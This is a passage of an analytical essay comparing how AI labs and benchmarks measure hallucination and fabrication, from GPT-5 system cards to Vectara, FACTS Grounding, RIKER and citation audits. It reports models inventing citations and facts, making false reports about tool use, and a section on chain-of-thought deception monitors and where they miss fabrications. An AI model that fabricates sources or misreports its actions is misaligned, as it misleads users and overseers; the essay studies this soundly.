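For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI collected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web while answering. A language model with web access then extracted the factual claims from each answer and checked them for minor and major errors. The resulting rate covers factual errors in general, not fabrications specifically.

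OpenAI released GPT-5 as a fast model, here called GPT-5 Main, which succeeded GPT-4o, and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, which succeeded o3. The figures come from the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card.

| | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
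| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 Main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-5 Thinking's error rates by claim (4.5%) and by response (4.8%) are surprisingly close, mainly because the response rate leaves out minor errors. Its answers averaged about 7.5 claims, so there was about one wrong claim for every three answers. If those errors were scattered at random, 29% of answers would contain at least one. Errors may also cluster in the same answers, which would lower the response rate further. The share of answers with any error, major or minor, could be anywhere from 4.8% to 34%.

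To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge the same extracted claims, and they agreed with the grader on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

The 75% agreement between the grader and people is weak support for a rate of 4.5%. If people considered 10% of claims wrong, a grader that passed every claim would agree with them 90% of the time. So 75% is poor agreement unless the sample contained an unusual number of doubtful claims, in which case it might be respectable. OpenAI doesn't report the sample's size or mix, and sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated from the agreement rate alone. The check also covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal errors in passages that the grader skipped.

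The comparison between models is more reliable, because false alarms would shrink the gap between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking made far fewer errors than o3, unless the grader was much more lenient towards GPT-5's writing style.

Error rates also differ a lot between sets of prompts. On FActScore's biography prompts, OpenAI reported an error rate for GPT-5 Thinking of 3.7% with browsing off and 1.0% with browsing on. In that test, o3 listed the claims in each response, and other copies of o3 checked them online in batches of ten, marking each true, false or unsure. On everyday prompts, also with browsing on, the same model's rate was 4.5%. Everyday prompts may be harder, or the two graders may differ in strictness.

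### GPT-5.2 and the gap between claims and responses

In December 2025 the company repeated the test on production-like prompts for OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The card shows the overall rates only in charts. Aigazine, a news site, gives these values for them:

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
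| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The error rate per claim is far lower than the rate per response. In its launch post for GPT-5.2, OpenAI explains that most responses contain many claims, and adds that the models that detected the errors may make errors themselves. The two rates are compatible. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and each answer has 7.5 claims, randomly scattered errors would affect about 5.8% of answers. If the answers had more claims than that, the errors must have clustered or many of them must have been minor.

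These figures are harder to reconcile with the ones from August. GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A better version of the model would normally lower both. OpenAI cautions that its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models, but a change in the prompts or the grader is a likelier cause of the mismatch. For example, splitting answers into more claims could have lowered the claim-level rate, and a broader definition of a "major" error could have raised the response-level rate.

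You therefore can't read the fall from 4.5% in August to 0.8% in December as progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2. Within the December test, the claim-level rate fell only from 1.1% to 0.8%, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Aigazine's headline improvement of "roughly 30 to 40 percent" fits the response-level comparison with GPT-5.1, which did worse than GPT-5.

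Someone who looked up GPT-5.2's hallucination rate at launch could have found 5.8%, 10.9% or "under 1%". *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relies on reporting by Mashable, gives 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. It does not state the unit. These numbers presumably describe answers without web access, because the post contrasts the 10.9% with a lower rate when browsing is on. OpenAI also reported that with browsing the rate was below 1% in each of five subject areas, including law, finance and news.

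### Flags for invention in real traffic

None of these rates separates fabrications from other errors. OpenAI came closer in its tests for deception. Before releasing GPT-5.2, it ran automated monitors over the model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that precedes an answer, in a large sample of real traffic. The monitors flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's traffic as deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. This count includes fabricated facts and citations, false reports about tools, and answers more confident than the reasoning behind them. The system card doesn't give a separate rate for fabrication.

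A monitor of this kind can catch a fabrication that a web search would miss, because the reasoning may show that the model had no source for a citation. But if the reasoning shows no doubt about an invented citation, the monitor has little evidence for flagging it.

By July 2026 OpenAI had developed a way to estimate such rates before release. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new final answer to each, and used another model to label the results. The rate of one label, "fabricated facts", apparently rose from GPT-5.5 to Sol. OpenAI did not consider the increase especially risky, saying that the overall rate was very low and that the judge for this category had lower precision than the others. Low precision is expected when the base rate is so low, and it makes a rise in flags weak evidence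 that fabrication rose.

### Conversations that users had flagged

The July card's dedicated hallucination test no longer used production-like prompts. It used anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. OpenAI has the new model answer the same prompt and reports two metrics:

- whether the new answer contains any factual error, which OpenAI calls the response-level hallucination rate;
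- whether it repeats the particular error that the user reported.

Suppose a user had reported the nonexistent study by Hartwell and Pryce in the invented paragraph about John Snow. A new model that leaves out that study but invents a different one would fail on the any-error metric and pass on the repeated-error metric. The repeated-error metric is probably more reliable, because the grader only has to check for a known error, but it misses new fabrications.

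In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI reports error rates on conversations selected because an earlier model got something wrong in them. It warns that these absolute rates should be much higher than the true error rates in ordinary use and should not be read as production rates.

The selection also affects comparisons between models. Two models might each make an error in 10% of all conversations, but on different subjects. If the set consists of the older model's failures, the older model would repeat many of them, while the newer one would make errors in only about 10% of those conversations. The newer model would look much better despite being equally reliable overall. OpenAI draws on several earlier models, which may weaken this effect but does not remove it.

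Users can also report only the errors they notice. Someone who asks about their own employer will spot a false statement about it, but far fewer people will look up a plausible journal citation. The set therefore probably has too few invented sources. Some reports may also be wrong.

When OpenAI updated the models in ChatGPT in August 2026, it used a broader test, described in *GPT-5.6* (2026). The test had three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grader with web access measured the share of claims that were wrong and the share of responses with at least one error, which no longer had to be major. OpenAI again stressed that these rates do not reflect how often errors occur in production.

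The August version of Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, on all three sets. Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family, improved on GPT-5.5 Instant by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. In the July card, OpenAI described Sol as making only "slightly fewer" factual errors than its predecessor. This is compatible with the August result because the July comparison used a different version of Sol and a different baseline, GPT-5.5.

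OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol on the flagged conversations, and that the difference was largest at the lowest reasoning settings. The hallucination sections of all three cards show the rates only in charts.

Updates do not always lower the rate. In October 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new version of GPT-6 Luna with shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), its answers to a set of health questions were about 12% shorter, but it had higher error rates than the version from three weeks earlier on all six factual-error metrics that OpenAI measured. Its error rates were still lower than those of the August model.

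### Where 12.2% and 4.2% come from

The most prominent figures for Astra are in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, where a table row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark" lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. The post does not say which evaluation this is, but the figures are probably not error rates on the flagged conversations.

The row is in a table of alignment results, next to tests of whether a model respects limits on what it may do. Elsewhere the post says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities on OpenAI's "capability-hallucination evaluation". That fits the figures in the row, since 12.2 divided by 4.2 is 2.9. A rate of 4.2% would also be very low for flagged conversations, where any factual error counts and OpenAI expects unusually high rates. GPT-5.2 Thinking had made a major error in 5.8% of ordinary conversations.

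If this inference is right, the benchmark detects when a model claims it can set a reminder but has no tool to do so. That is a kind of fabrication, but a model could score 0% and still invent studies in a long report.

The numbers also changed on the day of the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for the magazine Fortune:

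| Archived copy or check | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| September 3, from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| September 4, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are common and that companies should say what they changed when they revise a score.

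Variation of a few percentage points is a serious problem for a rate of 4.2%. Sol's rate is 2.9 times Astra's in the original figures and 4.7 times in the revised ones. Chance might explain the revision if the test is small. With 500 test items, a measured rate of 4.2% has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.4% to 6.0%. With 5,000 items, the interval is 3.6% to 4.8%, and a second run on the same model would almost never give 2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out to Forlini that the system card does not give the number of items.

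Both rates fell by a similar amount, 2.2 points for Astra and 2.8 for Sol. A grader with fewer false alarms would have roughly that effect, since false alarms add about the same number of points to each model's rate. A narrower definition of an inaccurate statement would also have roughly that effect. OpenAI has not explained the change in enough detail to identify the cause.

A footnote in the post states that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." For a test where higher is better, this plainly means the best result across the levels of reasoning, but for an error rate it could mean the best or the worst.

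### How Astra can also have a rate of 51%

The testing company Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, both at the highest reasoning setting, on the day Astra came out (*Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The rates come from AA-Omniscience, a short-answer test of factual knowledge.

Its hallucination rate leaves out every question that the model gets right. If $W$ is the number of wrong answers and $D$ the number of questions that the model declines to answer, then

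$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W + D}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't answer correctly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (86% of the remaining 43%) and declined about 6%.

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, show how much this denominator matters. The GPT-5 card lists the shares of correct and wrong answers when models had no web access. The last two columns are calculated from those shares.

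| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of all not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Thinking Mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

OpenAI calls the "Wrong" column the hallucination rate. GPT-5 Thinking's rate is 40% by that definition but would be 89% by AA-Omniscience's, for the same answers. The small GPT-5 Thinking Mini answers far fewer questions correctly, but it has the lowest rate by either definition because it usually declines when it doesn't have the answer.

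Astra's accuracy was four points higher than Sol's, according to Artificial Analysis, so its improvement did not come from refusing questions it could have answered. If Sol answered 56% of the questions correctly and Astra 60%, for example, Sol would have answered about 40% wrongly and declined 4%, while Astra would have answered 20% wrongly and declined 20%. Users would then get about half as many wrong answers from Astra.

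Astra can have rates of both 4.2% and 51% because the two tests calculate them differently. OpenAI's benchmark probably counts false statements about the model's abilities across all test items, while AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers among the questions Astra could not answer correctly. Both tests put Astra well ahead of Sol, but neither measures how many claims in a long answer are invented.

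### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's system cards for Claude focus on cases where a model should say it can't answer. Some tests use factual questions that the model may decline to answer, much as in SimpleQA. Others use questions with a false premise, such as what Hartwell and Pryce concluded in a 1987 study that doesn't exist. In tests with missing inputs, the prompt might be a request to summarize an attached report when nothing is attached.

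These tests can identify fabrication more clearly than a grader that searches the web. Since the study by Hartwell and Pryce does not exist, any account of its conclusions is invented, and the grader only has to check whether the answer treats the study as real. In a long answer about cholera, the grader would have to find the citation and then establish that no such study exists.

The disadvantage is that someone has to plan each trap in advance, whereas invented details in a long report usually appear without one, when a model fills a gap in an otherwise sound paragraph. None of Anthropic's three kinds of test requires a long answer or produces a rate per claim. A model that reliably flags a missing attachment may well invent fewer details in long texts too, but that would need a separate test.

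Results on missing inputs can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. OpenAI runs a similar test, in which it removes the images from questions about scientific charts and counts how often a model answers anyway. GPT-5.1 Thinking did so about 34% of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54% of the time on ordinary prompts and 89% of the time when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as a single integer. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the model putting the format instruction ahead of the option to abstain. Two companies could therefore report very different rates for the same model if one required a number and the other allowed an explanation.

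### Why the two companies' rates can't be ranked

If OpenAI reported that 10% of a model's responses in flagged conversations contained a factual error, and Anthropic reported that a Claude model accepted 10% of the false premises deliberately put to it, the two rates would not be comparable because they measure different kinds of failure.

The launch post for Astra leaves the Claude columns blank in the hallucination row. Running Claude on OpenAI's flagged conversations would not make the comparison entirely fair. Those conversations contain the failures of OpenAI's earlier models, so they are hardest for models with the same weaknesses. Claude would have an advantage that it might not have on conversations flagged by Claude users.

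A fair comparison would also have to use the same settings for every model. Browsing cut GPT-5 Thinking's error rate on biographies from 3.7% to 1.0%, a larger effect than many differences between models. Researchers would also need to check the grader separately on each company's answers, because Fiedler found that a judge can be much less accurate on one model family than on another. OpenAI does not break down its 75% agreement figure by model family.

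AA-Omniscience avoids several of these problems by giving every company's models the same questions. In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36% on it, compared with 86% for GPT-5.5. These rates are shares of the questions each model did not answer correctly. Opus 4.7 also gave fewer wrong answers as a share of all questions, at most 36% compared with about 37% for GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy recorded on the test at the time. The test doesn't show which of the two invents more in a 2,000-word report, because there the model chooses which facts to include and can leave out the ones it doesn't know.

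## Vectara, FACTS Grounding and RIKER: text written from supplied documents

When a model summarises a report or answers questions about a contract, the grader doesn't need to search the web, because only the document in the prompt counts as evidence. Many companies use models this way. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), software finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, and the model should answer from those passages alone. A claim is *grounded* if the document supports it.

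Vectara's leaderboard and Google's FACTS Grounding both give the grader the whole source document. This avoids one of SAFE's problems, that Google search snippets could leave out the evidence for a true claim. But the grader also flags true statements that the document doesn't contain, just as the leaflet definition in the John Snow example counted the Broad Street pump as a hallucination. RIKER, a newer test, comes much closer to measuring fabrication because it asks about things that don't exist in a set of synthetic documents.

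### How Vectara's classifier scores a summary

Vectara, a company that sells tools for building RAG systems, gives each model an article and asks for a short summary. It instructs the model to use only the article, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. A trained classifier called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then compares the summary with the article and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores below 0.5, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that are hallucinated.

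This is a response-level rate, so a summary with one unsupported detail counts the same as a summary with ten, provided both score below 0.5. The rate also leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise. Vectara lists each model's answer rate next to its hallucination rate, and its chart of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. Refusals could still affect the results, since a model with a 3.3% rate that skipped 5% of the articles would have a rate of about 8% if it had hallucinated on every one it skipped.

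Outsiders can't fully check the results. The articles are private, which stops companies from training their models on them, and Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* explains that the leaderboard uses the commercial version of HHEM rather than the free one. When Vectara upgraded the classifier, as described in its *HHEM 2.1*, it started a new leaderboard and kept the old one separate. This was sensible because a new classifier can change every model's rate even if the summaries stay the same.

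### Longer articles and higher rates

By 2025 the best models had similar scores at the top of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which still used its original set of about 1,000 articles in August of that year. In November Vectara replaced them with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 *tokens* (the words and word pieces that models read), or very roughly 24,000 English words. The new set covers fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half of it is complex material, such as a technical manual for an electronic device.

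Vectara reports much higher rates on the new set than on the old one. At launch, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM had slightly higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. With 7,700 articles, a rate of 3.3% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 points either way. But the rise from the old set to the new one has several possible causes. Vectara changed the prompt along with the articles, and the new articles were longer and more complex. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally increased with length.

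The length effect may arise partly because a response-level rate rises with the number of claims per response, even if each claim is equally reliable. The prompt allows a summary up to 20% as long as the article, so a 500-word article gets at most 100 words and a 10,000-word article can get 2,000. A model could also have a higher rate than another just because it writes fuller summaries. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which help identify such cases, but it doesn't publish a rate per claim.

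### What human annotations revealed

HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of that model's sound ones. It might still misjudge other writing styles more often, and a low flag rate doesn't show how many hallucinations it misses.

FaithBench, a set of summaries in which human experts marked the hallucinations, is a harder test of detectors. It consists of summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the easy cases are missing. Even the best detectors had accuracies near 50% on it, but this does not mean that half of the leaderboard's verdicts are wrong. This low accuracy matters more when two strong models have similar scores, because their remaining errors are likely to be hard cases.

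The annotations also showed that a yes-or-no flag treats very different things alike. FaithBench has a category for *benign* hallucinations, which are missing from the source but supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so a reader would accept or even welcome them. In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, a post on Vectara's blog, Xu and Mendelevitch discuss a passage that names the show *Weekly Idol* and its two hosts. DeepSeek-R1's summary called it a "South Korean television show". The passage doesn't mention South Korea, so the phrase counts as a hallucination, although it is true.

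Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) say in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that they built FaithJudge because existing detectors have limitations. FaithJudge is a language-model judge that uses a pool of hallucinations annotated by people. For example, annotators might have marked "South Korean" as benign in one summary and an invented air date as a serious error in another. Such examples distinguish benign details from serious errors much more clearly than a general instruction to look for unsupported claims. The paper applies this method to summaries, question answering and *data-to-text* tasks, where the model turns structured records into prose, and reports substantially better automated evaluation.

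FaithJudge needs human annotations, though, and will probably work best on mistakes that resemble the annotated ones. These limits may be why Vectara still used HHEM for its 7,700 articles.

### FACTS Grounding and its two judgements

FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, covers more than summarisation. Human raters wrote its 1,719 requests, each with a document from the web (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). The documents average 2,500 tokens and run to 32,000 at most. Most of the requests involve finding facts or summarising, and the largest subject areas are medicine and law. The benchmark is designed for long answers, although one published example is only a question about which famous economists a text mentions.

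A model can avoid unsupported claims by hardly making any. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could answer that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. Every word of that is grounded, and it's useless. FACTS Grounding therefore makes two judgements about each answer:

1. Does it address the request well enough? In the 2024 version, an answer failed only if all three judge models considered it inadequate.
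2. Does the document support every claim that needs support? A single unsupported claim makes the whole answer inaccurate.

A model's score is the share of its answers that pass both. Counting inadequate answers as failures lowered scores by 1 to 5 points in 2024 and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

Each judge model assesses grounding separately, and the benchmark averages their scores. The judges disagreed a lot. Of the same Gemini 1.5 Flash answers to the public requests, Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged 8.6%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.1% and GPT-4o 18.0%. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers higher than other models' answers, by 3.23% on average. Averaging scores from different companies' models reduces this bias, but it can't correct an error that all the judges make.

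### Version 2 and its stricter judges

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the requests and documents but replaced the three judges with two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and slightly changed the judges' instructions. They tested candidate judges on 320 answers that people had labelled. The paper gives each judge's precision and recall, from which we can work out the counts. People considered 252 of the answers grounded and 68 not.

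| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly flagged (of 252) | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 19 | 54 | 26% |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 20 | 29 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 33 | 42 | 44% |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 46 | 69 | 40% |

The new judges catch far more ungrounded answers than the old ones did, but more than half of their flags are wrong. On this sample, a judge that passed every answer would have been right 79% of the time, more often than either new judge. Such a judge would catch no ungrounded answers, so Cheng and colleagues reasonably chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers.

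If these error rates held for every model, scores would range only from about 42%, for a model whose answers were all ungrounded, to about 78%, for one whose answers were all grounded. The best published score, 74.2%, would then be close to the maximum.

| Company | Grounding scores in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 69.6%, GPT-5 mini 58.3%, GPT-5.1 50.0%, GPT-4.1 45.6%, o3 36.2%, o4-mini 29.3% |
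| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) 61.8%, Claude Sonnet 4 56.1%, Claude Opus 4.1 54.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4 54.7%, Grok 4 Fast 43.1% |

Most of these scores have a margin of about two points either way. o3 and o4-mini are below the supposed minimum of 42%, so the error rates from the 320 answers can't apply to them. Answers that failed to address the request may partly explain these low scores. The judges may also catch an answer with eight unsupported claims more easily than one with a single unsupported claim, which would make their sensitivity higher for the worst models. We therefore can't convert the scores into true rates with a single correction. The ranking is more reliable where the gaps are large, as between GPT-5 and o3.

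The best score fell from 83.6% in version 1, in 2024, to 74.2% in version 2, on the same requests. The judges became much stricter between versions, so the drop is not evidence that the models got worse.

The four highest scores belong to models from the two companies that supplied the judges. If the favouritism in version 2 is similar to the 3% in version 1, it could explain a few of the 12 points by which Claude Opus 4.5 trails Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not all of them.

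### Do reasoning models add more?

In Vectara's launch results, well-known reasoning models were above 10%, while the small Flash-Lite was at 3.3%. This fits the common claim that reasoning models add more unsupported material to summaries, but the models also differ in size, training and style, so reasoning may not explain the gap.

DeepSeek provides a closer comparison because it built its reasoning model R1 on V3. On Vectara's older articles, R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% and V3 had 3.9%, according to Xu and Mendelevitch. In *Deepseek-R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek-V3*, Vectara graded the summaries with both HHEM and the three judges from FACTS Grounding, so the conclusion doesn't depend on HHEM alone.

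R1 still had extra training that V3 lacked, and that training may be the cause. In an interview for Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models*, Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara blamed the fine-tuning rather than reasoning alone. A company that trains a model to reason has to preserve its other abilities, and Mendelevitch thought DeepSeek hadn't done that well enough.

FACTS Grounding gives mixed evidence on whether reasoning models do worse. In the 2024 version, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came last, about 17 points below GPT-4o. In version 2, o3 scored nine points below GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering. But GPT-5, which does, scored 24 points above GPT-4.1, and the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is also a reasoning model. The claim therefore holds for R1 and OpenAI's o-series but not for reasoning models in general. None of these comparisons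 switches reasoning on and off in the same model, which would be a proper test.

Even when reasoning models add more, the additions may be true. Xu and Mendelevitch found that R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding correct information from outside the source, as with *Weekly Idol*. About 73% of R1's flagged summaries would have to be benign for its rate of harmful additions to be as low as V3's total rate of 3.9%. V3 presumably made some benign additions too, so R1's benign share would have to be even higher for the two models to be equally reliable.

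How much a true addition matters depends on the reader. Someone who wants to know what *Weekly Idol* is loses nothing by also learning where it comes from. But a lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract could be badly misled if the summary includes a standard clause that this contract lacks. Vectara's prompt explicitly forbids outside knowledge, so R1 failed to follow instructions in that example, although it didn't fabricate anything.

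Neither leaderboard's published rate separates unsupported claims from contradictory ones. One of the judge prompts that Jacovi and colleagues tested labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, but the final score treats unsupported and contradictory sentences alike. Publishing the labels separately would help only partly, because "unsupported" covers both true additions and complete inventions. To tell those apart, the grader would have to check them against outside sources, and it would face the same search problems as SAFE.

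### RIKER: documents with known facts

RIKER avoids this by starting with a database of synthetic entities and facts, which fixed templates turn into readable documents (Roig, 2026, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*). No language model writes the documents or judges the answers. A program can compare each answer with the database, and a new random seed produces documents that no model has seen in training.

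Some questions ask for a fact in one document, and others require counting or combining facts across several. The fabrication rate comes from a third group, trap questions with no answer. These ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents or about a detail a particular document leaves out. Suppose the database contains 40 leases but no tenant called Ormond Fittings, and the question asks what rent Ormond Fittings pays. As with Anthropic's false-premise questions, any amount the model gives is invented, because the tenant doesn't exist.

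Roig tested 35 open-weight models from seven families, with up to 200,000 tokens of documents in the prompt. At 32,000 tokens, the best model, GLM 4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. The median model fabricated answers to about 25%, and only seven models stayed below 10%. Roig didn't test closed models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini.

These are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across several settings and types of hardware. GLM 4.5's rate was 1.19% under some settings and 1.88% under others. Both rates are consistent with 126 trap questions asked eight times each, which would make them 12 and 19 fabricated answers out of 1,008. The best model's exact figure therefore deserves little weight, but it is clearly far below the median.

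RIKER's fabrication rate covers only trap questions, which have no answer in the documents. If one in 20 questions from real users were of this kind, a model that fabricates on 25% of them would do so in about 1.3% of all its answers. RIKER's answers are also short, typically a single fact, so a 25% rate doesn't mean that a quarter of the claims in a long report are invented.

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent them. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Zhipu's GLM 4.5 Air both answered about 90% of single-document questions correctly, so a test with only answerable questions would have rated them about the same. But Llama fabricated answers to 49.5% of the trap questions, compared with 3.4% for GLM 4.5 Air.

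Roig concludes that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size. I think the results show that both are poor guides. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the smaller 8B version. Within families, the fabrication rates of Alibaba's Qwen models ranged from 7% to 57%, and GLM's rate rose with each release, from 1.2% for version 4.5 to 7.0% for 4.6 and 16.3% for 4.7.

### Context length and temperature

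Roig describes longer context as the main cause of increased fabrication. The table gives each model's lowest fabrication rate on trap questions.

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4% | 7.4% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
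| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | not tested |

Fabrication rates rose modestly between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median rise was about four percentage points among the 26 models tested at both lengths, and the rate fell for seven of them. At 200,000 tokens, some models fabricated far more often. GLM 4.6 went from fabricating answers to one trap question in seven to more than two in three, while Qwen3 Next barely changed. The two models had identical rates at 32,000 tokens, so anyone choosing a model for long documents would have to test it at the length of those documents.

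The lowest rate rose from 3.2% to 10.3% at 200,000 tokens, but this partly reflects a different group of models. Only 11 models were tested at that length, and GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 weren't among them because they don't support prompts that long.

Roig also varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. People often recommend a temperature of zero for factual work, which makes the model always pick the most likely next token. Roig argues against always using zero, partly because a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, context length and hardware.

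Roig compared a temperature of zero with three higher settings (0.4, 0.7 and 1.0). If temperature made no difference, one of the higher settings would do best in about 75% of combinations and zero in about 25%. In Roig's results, a higher setting did best in 53% and zero in 47%, which slightly favours zero for avoiding fabrication.

The stronger argument against temperature zero is that models get stuck repeating themselves more often. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B ran on until it hit the output limit in 14% of its responses at temperature zero, compared with 2% at temperature 1.0. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%. At 32,000 tokens, most models hardly ever did this at any temperature.

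## Audits of scholarly references that models write from memory

Publishers register most journal articles in public databases, which are the closest equivalent for scholarly references to RIKER's database of known facts. A grader can look up a reference there without having to judge a claim. Most audits of this kind test models without web access, so the references come from what the models retained from training.

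### 636 references checked by hand

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short papers on first-year college topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. The 84 papers cited 636 works, and the researchers searched for each one in Google Scholar, library catalogues, Amazon, publishers' websites and elsewhere. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched an actual work, so a real article with the wrong journal name was an error rather than a fabrication. For each apparent fabrication, they also browsed the cited journal issue.

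The audit found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. For journal articles, the rate was 73% with GPT-3.5 and 18% with GPT-4. For book chapters, it was 70% with both models, though GPT-4 cited only 23 chapters. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive mistake, most often in the date or the volume and page numbers.

This is slow work, and later audits cover tens of thousands of references, so they use a formula instead of the librarian's judgement to decide what counts as a "near match".

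### One invented reference, step by step

Suppose a model cites this work, made up for this example:

> Snow, J. (1855). *The Water Pumps of Soho and the Spread of Cholera*.

The author is real and the title is not. A typical checker handles the reference in four steps:

1. It splits the text into author, year, title and, if there is one, DOI (the permanent code that publishers register for a work).
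2. It looks up the DOI in Crossref, the main registry of such codes, and searches for the title in Crossref and in broader indexes such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Some checkers also search arXiv, a repository of preprints.
3. It scores each record that comes back for similarity to the reference.
4. It accepts the reference if the best score reaches a threshold and flags it otherwise.

Checking only whether a reference's DOI works is a weak test. In HALLMARK, Kim and colleagues found that this check catches 22% of bad references, and that fewer than half of their valid references had a DOI. Models also attach working DOIs to the wrong papers.

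For the third step, Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, uses a score out of 100:

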